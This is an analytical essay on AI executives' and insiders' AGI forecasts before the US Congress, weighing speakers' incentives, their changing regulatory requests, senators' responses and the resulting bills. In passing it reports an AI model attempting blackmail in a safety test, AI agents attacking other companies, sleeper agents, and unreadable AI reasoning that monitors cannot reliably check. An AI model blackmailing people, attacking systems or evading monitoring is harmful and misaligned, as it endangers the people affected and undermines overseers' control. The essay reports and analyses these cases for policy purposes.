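A witness's bias makes a forecast less informative, but it does not make the forecast evidence for the opposite view. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. A disinterested expert would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it were not, so hearing that prediction should raise her estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. If a chief executive would also predict it 90% of the time if it were coming, but 60% of the time if it were not, his prediction should raise her estimate only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. If he would predict it whether or not it were coming, her estimate should stay at 30%.

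A warning is more informative if it goes against the speaker's interests. An executive who tells Congress that his product may become dangerous invites regulation and gives future victims a statement they can use in court to show that the company foresaw the harm. Amodei has asked Congress to leave companies exposed to such lawsuits. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he argued on 30 November 2026 that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey AI regulations. He also wanted states to be free to go beyond the federal minimum in many areas. A company seeking lenient rules would normally want compliance to protect it from lawsuits and a single federal standard to override state laws.

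Some of Amodei's other requests suit Anthropic. On the same day he supported three bills to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The bills would hold back Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales, but do little harm to Anthropic. OpenAI backed them too. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. There are security arguments for both measures, but they would also help Anthropic commercially, so his support for them is weak evidence about his motives.

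The timing of Anthropic's warnings has attracted suspicion. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the deal could be enforced. Outside observers linked the appeal to Anthropic's valuation, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Amodei's November essay appeared two weeks after the shares began trading. The shares rose more than 10% on the day the essay appeared, but it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay, because they had fallen the week before and Reuters had just reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption.

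Investors reacted to a passage in the essay in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own where it could and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading, Mynavi News reported. Whether or not Amodei intended it, an essay about slowing AI down also advertised what Anthropic's AI could do. The commentator saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, believed that Amodei was earnest and that Anthropic also benefited from the fear of powerful AI.

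### How the executives' requests changed

An executive who asks for regulation because he expects dangerous AI should ask for more of it as the expected date approaches. The table compares each forecast with the request that accompanied it.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Main request on safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | AGI "may take a long time" | Licences from a new agency, tests and outside audits |
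| July 2023 | Amodei | Serious biological danger in 2 to 3 years | Compulsory tests, with failed models kept off the market |
| May 2025 | Altman | AGI by January 2029 | One light federal framework and no approval before release |
| June 2025 | Clark, for Anthropic | Powerful AI possible by late 2026 or early 2027 | More government testing, but too early to make it compulsory |
| June 2026 | Altman | None reported with the request | More money for government testing and no approval before release |
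| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI likely if trends continue for "a year or two longer" | Compulsory outside tests and government power to block release |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman | No date | Limits on superintelligence through standards shared by developers |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | "Everything is happening faster" | Government power to block training as well as release, and a waiting period |

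Altman asked for weaker regulation as his AGI forecast became more definite. In 2023 he proposed licences with AGI in mind, so a company confident of building AGI within four years should have needed a licence more urgently. But in 2025 he told the Commerce Committee that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

A year later, Altman returned to Washington and urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal sign-off before a model's release, according to unnamed people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just asked companies to voluntarily let the government test models for up to 30 days before release. Under Altman's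 plan, the government would be better at finding dangers but would gain no power to stop a release.

Premature standards and European-style delays, the main reasons Altman gave senators in 2025, are real problems. He was also speaking to a different audience, because the committee's chairman opposed European-style rules and the new administration wanted fewer barriers to AI. OpenAI also had more to lose. A licence for models that did not yet exist would have cost it almost nothing in 2023, but by 2026 it could have delayed the company's next product. An honest change of mind and a wish to avoid that delay would both have led him to the same request, and it is not clear from the public record which did.

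In November 2026 Altman moved part of the way back to his earlier position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence could become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for me" because he loved technological acceleration, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. But he and Brockman addressed the essay to other developers and did not ask Congress for a law. Standards agreed among the leading companies might restrain a dangerous race or might favor those companies over newcomers, and it would be hard to know which without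 outside supervision.

Amodei's requests became weaker and then much stronger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take and how to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws for AI developers in California, New York and Illinois. He said the evidence had changed in the previous few months because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models posed serious cybersecurity risks, and he expected that biological risks might follow soon.

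This reasonably explains why Anthropic moved from supporting transparency rules to supporting binding ones. It fits his testimony less well, because he had already asked Congress for binding rules in July 2023. Anthropic may have settled for the laws it thought it could get. In the June essay he wrote that transparency and similar measures had "felt like all that was possible".

By the end of November, Anthropic's CEO wanted the government to be able to stop the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release. Companies would also have to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He argued that companies could not police themselves, since a single company that defected could endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as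 Democrats eye oversight*).

Anthropic had adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It was testing a 14-day wait before a new model could help improve later ones, and it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice when, by his account, American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it. Some AI safety experts thought even the proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

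Altman and Amodei run rival companies with similar products, investors and forecasts, but in June 2026 Altman opposed government approval before release and Amodei asked for it. A shared commercial interest cannot explain both positions. Their businesses differ in one relevant way, in that Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and may lose less from strict rules, or even gain.

### Dates given to Congress and dates given to the public

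Another test is to compare the witnesses' testimony with what they said elsewhere at about the same time. An executive who exaggerated to impress legislators would give Congress earlier or firmer dates than they gave other audiences.

In 2023, Altman and Amodei gave forecasts outside Congress that they had not given in their testimony. Six days after Altman testified without giving a date for AGI, he, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that AI might conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years. Amodei gave senators no date for human-level AI either. Two weeks after the July hearing, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview in which Amodei said that in two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. That is a much lower standard than AGI, but it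 was the kind of estimate Blumenthal had wanted when he raised "superhuman AI".

Altman was more open in 2025, when he included his AGI date in his written testimony. About five weeks later, he wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that systems able to reach new insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to work in the real world might arrive in 2027. He had given the committee the same years, and only the 2026 prediction is noticeably firmer in the essay.

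The executives do not seem to have saved their boldest forecasts for Congress. This has innocent explanations. Senators asked mostly about other subjects, an answer has to fit into a few minutes, and the law against false statements encourages caution. An executive may also want investors and recruits to expect AGI soon without prompting legislators to regulate it. Comparing their testimony with their statements elsewhere can't rule that out, and the comparison covers only a few statements by two men.

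### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best evidence of insiders' sincerity is what they risked by speaking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the exit agreements that Saunders later described to senators. The agreements banned criticism of the company for life, and even acknowledging that they existed was a breach. Staff who refused to sign could lose vested equity, which they had already earned and which was often worth more than the rest of their savings.

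Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. By the time Saunders testified that September, the threat was public and OpenAI had withdrawn it.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign before OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms. He said he had left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. If OpenAI kept its promise, refusing may have cost him much less than he expected. But he expected to lose the money when he refused, so his choice is still good evidence that he meant what he said. It does not make his date for automated AI research more likely to be right, because people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

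The agreements also distorted what Congress could learn, because staff who signed could praise OpenAI but not criticise it. Before May 2024, the public therefore heard less criticism than employees might have offered. Inviting dissatisfied former staff to testify creates the opposite bias. Nobody knows which bias was larger, because nobody has published how many people signed or what they would have said.

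### Whether people in the industry expect AGI sooner

A fair test of whether an employer's interests shape its staff's forecasts would be to ask company researchers and independent experts with similar knowledge the same question.

The closest large survey covers both groups together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. The 10% figure is close to what Saunders told Blumenthal, although Saunders was describing a catastrophically dangerous system. The median researcher expected such machines much later than Altman expected AGI, but the survey's definition was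 stricter than his.

Grace and colleagues asked two questions that sound almost the same, but the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116 when they asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. That 69-year difference is far larger than the gap between most executives and most academics who testified. Part of any difference between insiders and outsiders may therefore come from what they think AGI means.

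In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, also asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Concern about the pace of AI clearly goes beyond a few chief executives, but signing risked little because the statement asked only for the means to slow down.

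The six hearings with the main forecasts had 22 places for witnesses, and eight of them (36%) went to people representing companies that build AI or supply its chips and data centres. These six are not a sample of all AI hearings. Industry's share varied widely, from none of the four witnesses at the insiders' hearing in September 2024 to all four in May 2025. The May 2025 panel is the clearest case of a shared interest. All four executives urged senators to streamline policy for AI projects, according to The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts.

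### Tests of sincerity and tests of accuracy

A committee judging a witness needs to know whether he believes his forecast and whether it is likely to be right. The available evidence is much better on the first question.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The witness gains if people believe him | How far to discount an unsupported claim | That the claim is false |
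| The witness gave up money to speak | That he probably believed the warning | That his date is right |
| His requests changed while his forecast did not | That something besides the forecast drives his requests | Whether that was new evidence, politics or profit |
| He was vaguer before Congress than elsewhere | That senators did not get his full view | Whether he was hiding it or nobody asked |
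| Colleagues share his forecast | That it is not a private sales pitch | That they reached it independently |
| He gave dated probabilities that people later checked | Something about his accuracy, if there are many of them | His motives |

Only the last row bears directly on accuracy. A committee could get more such evidence by asking each witness to file a few probabilities for events due within a year or two, along with a statement of what they stand to gain. It could then base some of its trust in a witness on how accurate those forecasts were, whether the witness is an executive with billions at stake or a former employee with nothing to gain.

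## How legislators responded at the hearings

Members of Congress rarely disputed the forecasts they heard. Some repeated a witness's date as a reason to legislate, and a few pressed for a more precise one. Others doubted the witness, usually because of the company or money behind the testimony. Most often, members moved on to a subject they already knew, such as children, elections, jobs or China.

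A member's response could vary within a single hearing. Blumenthal opened the September 2024 hearing with a date for AGI and closed it by saying that the date "shouldn't be that important".

### The subjects senators raised

The table lists what each senator raised at two of the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings, according to the transcripts that Hendrix published.

| Senator | July 2023 | September 2024 |
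|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal, Democrat | Biological attacks, superhuman AI, elections, incident reports, open models | AGI, safety teams, whistleblowers, elections, images of child abuse, China |
| Hawley, Republican | Google's stake in Anthropic, chips and Taiwan, low-paid workers in Kenya, payment for personal data | OpenAI's safety work, China |
| Klobuchar, Democrat | Faked election videos, phone scams, access to social media data | Pay for journalists, faked election videos |
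| Blackburn, Republican | Children, privacy, musicians | Privacy, AI agents, musicians |
| Durbin, Democrat | Absent | Whether government has the expertise to regulate |
| Kennedy, Republican | Absent | Notices to consumers, licences, liability |
| Padilla, Democrat | Absent | Government testing, how training data affect a model |

Blumenthal was the only senator at either hearing to raise a date for dangerous or human-level AI, apart from a quip by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. When Russell told her that his team had negotiated for three years to study a social media platform's data before the company withdrew, she replied that on AI "we don't really have three years". Besides Blumenthal, Blackburn was the only senator to mention AGI by name, in a question to Toner in 2024.

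Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended in 2024, gives AGI more prominence. It groups the senators' concerns under four headings: election interference, deepfakes and voice cloning, the dangers of AGI, and protection for whistleblowers. But the list does not show how many senators raised each concern or for how long. Counting mentions of "AGI" has problems too, because it would miss Blumenthal's remarks on "superhuman AI" in July 2023 and give Blackburn's single question the same weight as his opening statement.

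Senators often asked about subjects they already had bills on. Klobuchar and Kennedy had one to pay journalists for their work, and Klobuchar and Hawley had another to ban faked videos of election candidates. Blackburn was promoting a bill to protect people's voices and likenesses. A date for AGI didn't help any of them pass a bill. Klobuchar told the 2024 hearing that two of her election bills had cleared committee, but that the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, was holding them up.

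Voters' interests also shaped how senators responded. Blackburn represents Tennessee, where many people earn a living from music. In 2023 she described how the country singer Martina McBride, while building a playlist on Spotify, had to refresh the suggestions 13 times before the service offered a song by a woman. To Blackburn, this showed that software could already limit an artist's career.

Some of these changes of subject were also arguments about AI. In July 2023, after Amodei described how Anthropic trained its models to be ethical, Blackburn told him that good intentions did not reassure her. She said nobody had intended social media to harm children or put them in touch with drug dealers, and Congress was now trying to clean up the results.

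Hawley raised the issue of jobs by asking about people who already worked for AI companies. He cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that contractors in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen disturbing text for ChatGPT. Amodei replied that Anthropic's training method, in which one copy of a model helps train another, reduced the need for such work. Hawley later asked whether companies should pay people whose data they used. Bengio said that payment would make sense where an output closely resembled a copyrighted work, but that outputs often could not be traced to one source.

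Durbin and Kennedy asked in 2024 whether Congress could regulate AI at all. Durbin pointed out that the government had inspired, funded and staffed the Manhattan Project, while private companies were building AI. He doubted that officials could regulate an industry without a team to match its own. Mitchell thought they could hire the right people, but admitted that technology companies were offering million-dollar pay packages. Kennedy demanded to know what good a licence would do. He told the witnesses that the American people did not understand them, adding, "And frankly, many times, neither do I."

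A short timeline makes both questions harder to answer. If AGI is 20 years away, the government can train experts and Congress can learn the subject, but if it is three years away, Congress has to write rules with roughly what it knows now.

### Members who repeated a forecast

In his written statement for the July 2023 hearing, Amodei put the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks two to three years away. Blumenthal had read the statement before he opened the hearing, and he told the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at two years". He added that it might be shorter because chips were becoming faster and more numerous and algorithms were becoming more effective. He had taken the low end of Amodei's range and attributed it to several witnesses, though neither Bengio nor Russell gave a date for biological attacks when they spoke.

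Bartz (2023), in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, reported for Reuters that both parties were worried about malicious uses of AI, especially biological attack. Her Republican example was Hawley, who had called for safeguards to ensure the technology was good for Americans. The transcript supports a narrower claim, because Hawley and Blackburn were the only Republicans present and neither spoke about biological weapons. Hawley's nightmare was a world in which AI belonged to "one or two or three corporations that are basically governments under themselves".

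Both parties were alarmed about AI, but at this hearing only Blumenthal voiced alarm about biological attacks, so the hearing is weak evidence that Amodei's forecast had persuaded Republicans. The difference may have helped Blumenthal and Hawley work together, because each could support a law without sharing the other's fear. Hawley wanted Americans to be able to sue AI companies, and Blumenthal wanted a new regulator.

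Blumenthal used the forecast in his questions. He asked Amodei whether a law should set qualifications for the people who test models, and whether companies should have to report incidents and build in a way to stop a system that gets out of control. Amodei agreed with all three proposals. He expected tests to clear at least one model that later proved dangerous, so he thought the government would also need a way to recall or modify models after release.

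Blumenthal also told the witnesses that the 2024 election was part of the time horizon, because nothing focused Congress's attention like an election. The election was 15 months away, sooner than the earliest date in Amodei's written forecast. All three witnesses then described the danger of disinformation.

Blumenthal's account of superhuman AI was less precise than any witness's forecast. He imagined a system that might, on its own, develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president or contaminate Washington's water supply. Amodei's forecast of two to three years, however, concerned what people could do with AI's help. Someone who heard only Blumenthal might have thought scientists expected AI systems to launch their own attacks by 2025.

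In September 2024 Blumenthal gave one to three years as the latest prediction for AGI, the shortest range that Toner had reported from inside the companies. He also called the prospect "here and now", a phrase he had used in July 2023. His first estimate, also from July 2023, was that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, or about July 2025. The earliest date in his new range was September 2025. Repeating the most alarming estimate can help a legislator win attention, but it makes the next warning easier to dismiss if the prediction fails.

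The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's June 2025 hearing was about competition with China, and the transcript lists eight members of each party as present. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a clip from *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity. He warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", according to the commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Wildeford called the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

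That is one enthusiast's judgement, based on the moments that interested him most. Krishnamoorthi was equally worried about China. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quotes him as saying that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", which would try to "surveil and suppress us at every turn". He treated AGI as a real prospect, and feared both that China would use it as a weapon and that nobody would control it. He gave no date for AGI in either remark. thezvi welcomed the hearing as progress but thought it was still far too obsessed with beating China.

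### Members who asked how soon

At the end of the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal said he would not ask the "64 billion question" of when AI would be as smart as people, but he invited anyone who wished to answer it. Saunders gave his 10% estimate for something catastrophically dangerous, the only probability a witness gave in answer to a senator that day. Blumenthal then moved on to Harris without asking what Saunders would count as catastrophic or how likely he thought AGI itself was.

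Blackburn had asked Toner a more precise question, which was how an AI's ability to think differs from its ability to act, and whether that difference mattered for AGI. According to Hendrix's transcript, Toner answered partly with an idea from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, in which an AI would receive a sum of money, perhaps $100,000, and return some time later with a million dollars it had made by running a business. Toner was not sure of the exact figure. It would be far easier to check whether an AI had passed that test than whether it was as smart as a person, but Blackburn had run out of time and did not ask when Toner expected one to pass.

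Hawley never asked when dangerous AI would arrive, but in July 2023 Amodei gave his most pointed dates, 2025 or 2026, when Hawley asked the witnesses for their top recommendations. Amodei had also volunteered a forecast earlier that day, when Hawley asked about Taiwan.

Gallego's question in September 2026 about AI reasoning that people could no longer read was narrower than Blumenthal's, and it got a clearer answer. Hobbhahn said this had first happened a year earlier. Liu reports that he was then asked how anyone could monitor such systems, and said researchers had no reliable technical solution. They could train other models to interpret the reasoning, but he called that "a very brittle solution". A senator who asks about one ability can learn whether it already exists and what to do about it, whereas asking when AI will match people will probably produce a date that depends on the witness's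 definition.

### Members who doubted the witness

When Amodei testified in 2023, Hawley started with Anthropic's ownership. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10%, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said it was not doing so at the time and that he could not speak to the future. When Amodei described training Claude on written principles, Hawley asked whether they included not helping massive companies make a profit. Hawley thought that what counted as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology.

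Hawley doubted that a company's idea of safety would serve the public. He did not challenge the two-to-three-year forecast, and no senator at the 2023 or 2024 hearing argued that AGI was decades away.

He was more direct in September 2024. He said that executives who had testified before the subcommittee "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". He was referring to what he called their rosy predictions that AI would be wonderful for American workers. He thought former employees had less incentive to be optimistic. He then asked Toner to explain her public claim that Altman had given OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She kept within her confidentiality obligations, but mentioned press reports that the respected expert OpenAI had hired to lead its preparedness work no longer had that role.

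Blumenthal was doubtful, recalling that Altman had described an earlier version of the technology to him in his office and assured him that safeguards would prevent the dangers. He also complained that technology companies always say they favour regulation, "just not that regulation".

Harris told two stories from the industry that helped Blumenthal question executives' support for regulation while accepting their warnings. Harris said people at two or more of the biggest technology companies talk about regulators as a bear that eats the slowest runner, so a company needs only to point to a rival that behaves worse. In California, he had seen lobbyists ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may" in bills, which turned duties into suggestions.

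At a House hearing in June 2025, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about sleeper agents and the test in which Claude had tried blackmail. Clark tried to reassure him that safety testing might reduce the risks. Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

In all these exchanges, members trusted warnings from executives and former employees more than reassurances, because they assumed that a company wants people to think its products are safe. By September 2026, Hawley had begun to distrust the warnings too.

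### Liability and China in September 2026

Before Hawley chaired the hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, several chief executives had warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence and had called for regulation. Hawley told the hearing he did not know whether the warning was accurate, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He objected to what he said the companies also wanted, including an exemption from antitrust law and a hand in writing the rules.

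LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* quotes Hawley summarizing the executives' position as "our product is out of control" followed by "we're not responsible for it". Hawley answered all of their proposals with "no, no, no" and wanted to hold the companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world".

The safety argument for the antitrust exemption is that rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. Hawley saw the exemption as collusion. It could allow either a coordinated slowdown for safety or collusion, depending on what the companies agreed to and who supervised them.

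Liability suited Senator Hawley, who would not judge the AGI forecasts, because a court can make a company pay for harm its product has caused without deciding how soon AGI will arrive. He said he was willing to predict that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they trained their models.

Hawley may be right about the harms he described, such as an AI agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or stops a bank from paying its customers. A large company could pay for such damage, and insurers would want to know how it prevents them. The existential risk he declined to judge is different because extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. By putting that risk aside, he could propose a liability rule that both parties might accept, but the rule would do least about the danger that executives had described.

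According to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, had announced a bill earlier that month to ban superintelligence, and he pointed out that the companies' leaders admitted they did not fully understand the technology and were losing control of it. Sanders treated this admission as a reason to stop the companies, unlike Hawley, who treated it as an excuse they should not be allowed to use.

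Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more worried about China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that America had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but did not want to fall behind China. She said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

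Legislators in both parties shared this worry. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too.

Gallego disagreed, finding it hard to believe that a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let AI agents operate unchecked in a tightly controlled economy. This is a good reason to expect China to restrict publicly available agents, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow research inside its laboratories, where a government might tolerate more risk to gain an advantage. Kokotajlo gave Peters and Ernst a different answer. According to LaCasse, he argued that if American developers put fewer resources into improving AI, China's progress would slow too.

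At a hearing of one of his subcommittees in 2024, Hawley complained to Toner that witnesses kept raising the race with China to persuade Congress to do little or nothing, and asked her to explain why that was wrong. Two years later, fellow Republicans made much the same case at a subcommittee hearing he chaired.

Other members discussed steps that didn't depend on settling either question. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, brought up AI-assisted fraud and harm to children, then asked about incident reports. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never disclose many of the incidents. Blumenthal dismissed the safety pledge that companies had signed at the White House the day before, which President Trump had called "morally binding". He said companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan.

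### Altman's absence

Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI earlier in September and asked Altman for details of the attack on Hugging Face. On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough access to judge how safe OpenAI's models were. A company spokesman told Scripps News that the attack was a warning about increasingly capable AI, and that OpenAI had investigated it and published a detailed report.

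Senators did not get to question Altman publicly because, according to Hawley, he declined to attend. OpenAI did not dispute this but said the invitation had arrived on the Friday before a Wednesday hearing, Roll Call reported. That is short notice for a chief executive, though the company did not say it had offered another date or witness.

Altman's absence mattered for the forecasts as well as the investigation. In May 2025 he had told the Senate that he was confident of AGI before January 2029. Had he attended sixteen months later, senators could have asked whether he still was, and what OpenAI would do if its agents attacked another company. They heard instead from METR, which had investigated the incident from outside, and from Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, neither of whom could speak for the company about its plans.

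House Democrats had also tried to question AI executives that August. As the minority, they could ask executives to appear but could not compel them. A subpoena from the Senate subcommittee would have needed support from other senators, some of whom were less eager than Hawley to confront the industry.

### What members heard in private

An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers. Members may have learned more in those meetings than they would have from five-minute rounds of questions. But the public cannot read what OpenAI told them about its models or timelines, and members cannot easily check whether their colleagues were told the same thing.

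Congress had used closed sessions on AI since 2023. Between September and December of that year Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" without press or public. Guests included the heads of leading AI companies, and one forum was about doomsday scenarios. Schumer's bipartisan working group published a report in 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but Scripps News says that Congress did little to follow it up. Because the forums were closed, the public can't trace the report's recommendations to what any executive claimed there.

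Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner, briefed senators privately in September 2026. In a closed briefing, a scientist can speculate without a stray remark reaching the news, and senators can ask basic questions without embarrassment. But if he gave them a date for dangerous AI, outsiders couldn't compare it with his public statements or check its accuracy later. The public has to rely on what attendees choose to repeat, and attendees are likely to remember the most striking claim better than its conditions.

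Blumenthal twice disclosed part of a private conversation. In one case, he paraphrased an assurance about safeguards that Altman had given him a year or more earlier. If he remembered it correctly, the promise was very broad, but only those present know what Altman said.

Blumenthal brought up the other conversation, with Amodei, at the July 2023 hearing. He said Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts to test its model, while another company, which he thought Amodei had mentioned, had basically used graduate students. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but said he did not want to call out any company, because they were all still working out how to do it. He did not name the company or confirm the story. Because the rival is unnamed in Hendrix's transcript, it could not respond to this serious accusation about its safety tests, and investigators could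 not check it.

Witnesses can publish a forecast while keeping dangerous evidence private. For example, Amodei could show the details of Anthropic's biology study only to officials and still tell the public which ability he expected, by what date, and how likely he thought it was.

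## Whether the forecasts shaped legislation

By early December 2026, three and a half years after Altman first testified, Congress had not passed a general AI safety law. It had enacted one provision that mentions AGI, a section of a defence act that orders the Pentagon to study it. Members had also proposed many bills, some with the audits, incident reports and powers to block a model that witnesses had requested. The effect of the testimony is hard to isolate because executives and insiders gave the same warnings in essays, interviews and private meetings. Members may also have been responding to an attack by OpenAI's agents on a real company in July 2026.

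### A test for influence

Three questions help to show whether testimony influenced a bill or report:

1. Does the measure, or a statement by its sponsors, cite the testimony?
2. Did it come after the hearing?
3. Would another cause, such as an incident, an election or lobbying, have been enough to produce it?

A hearing cannot have prompted a bill that members had already announced, but a bill introduced after a hearing may have nothing to do with it. On 15 May 2025 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a Senate bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. A week earlier Altman had told another Senate committee that he was confident of AGI before January 2029, but the bill owed much more to complaints about his company than to his forecast.

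A senator's citing testimony in support of a bill is some evidence that the testimony shaped it, but a senator who already wants a law may quote any witness who supports it. Testimony may also have influenced a bill that another event prompted. For example, a witness might persuade a member in 2024, but the member might wait to introduce a bill until an attack in 2026 made colleagues willing to listen.

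Forecasts also reach legislators outside hearings. If a bill's sponsor quotes an executive's blog post, the forecast has had some influence, but not through testimony.

### The biological warning of 2023

On 25 July 2023, Amodei gave the Judiciary subcommittee his forecast about biological attacks. A week earlier, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had announced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act. It would have required the federal health department to assess whether AI could help people develop dangerous pathogens. At the same time, Markey announced a second bill that would have required a strategy for public health threats from AI.

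Amodei's testimony cannot have prompted the two bills, which already existed when he testified. Earlier testimony might have helped prompt them, since Jason Matheny of RAND had raised the subject with senators in March. Anthropic had also briefed officials privately before the hearing, but nobody outside those meetings knows whether its findings reached the sponsors. Both bills expired with that Congress in January 2025.

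Blumenthal and Hawley published the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after the hearing. They proposed an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, and legal liability for those companies when their systems cause harm. They also wanted export controls, disclosure of training data, a public database of harmful incidents, and protection for consumers and children.

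The witnesses probably made some difference, since the senators held the hearings partly to work out what a law should contain. But most of the framework's ideas have an earlier source than Amodei. Altman proposed licences in May. In June, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Blumenthal raised incident reports at the July hearing, and Amodei only agreed with him.

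The framework does not include Amodei's forecast, and it mentions neither biological weapons nor a date by which Congress should act. The forecast might explain why the senators moved quickly, but Blumenthal had called for action before he heard it. The senators never turned the whole framework into a single bill.

A later proposal is a closer match in subject. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and several colleagues published a plan to prevent AI from helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or launch cyberattacks. They introduced it as a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, that December. Amodei's warning could have contributed, but by then President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had directed federal agencies to evaluate the same dangers, and researchers had published studies of them. The bill expired within weeks,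 when the Congress ended.

### From the insiders' hearing to a whistleblower bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act eight months after Saunders and Toner testified, and the bill addresses problems they had described. Toner had said that an employee might see a dangerous practice that broke no law. The bill would protect staff who report a company's failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. Saunders had described flaws that would have let engineers steal OpenAI's models. The bill would also protect staff who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology.

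An employee whose company retaliated could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and could win reinstatement and twice the lost pay. A company could not use an employment contract to remove these rights. Three of Grassley's co-sponsors, Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar, had attended the insiders' hearing.

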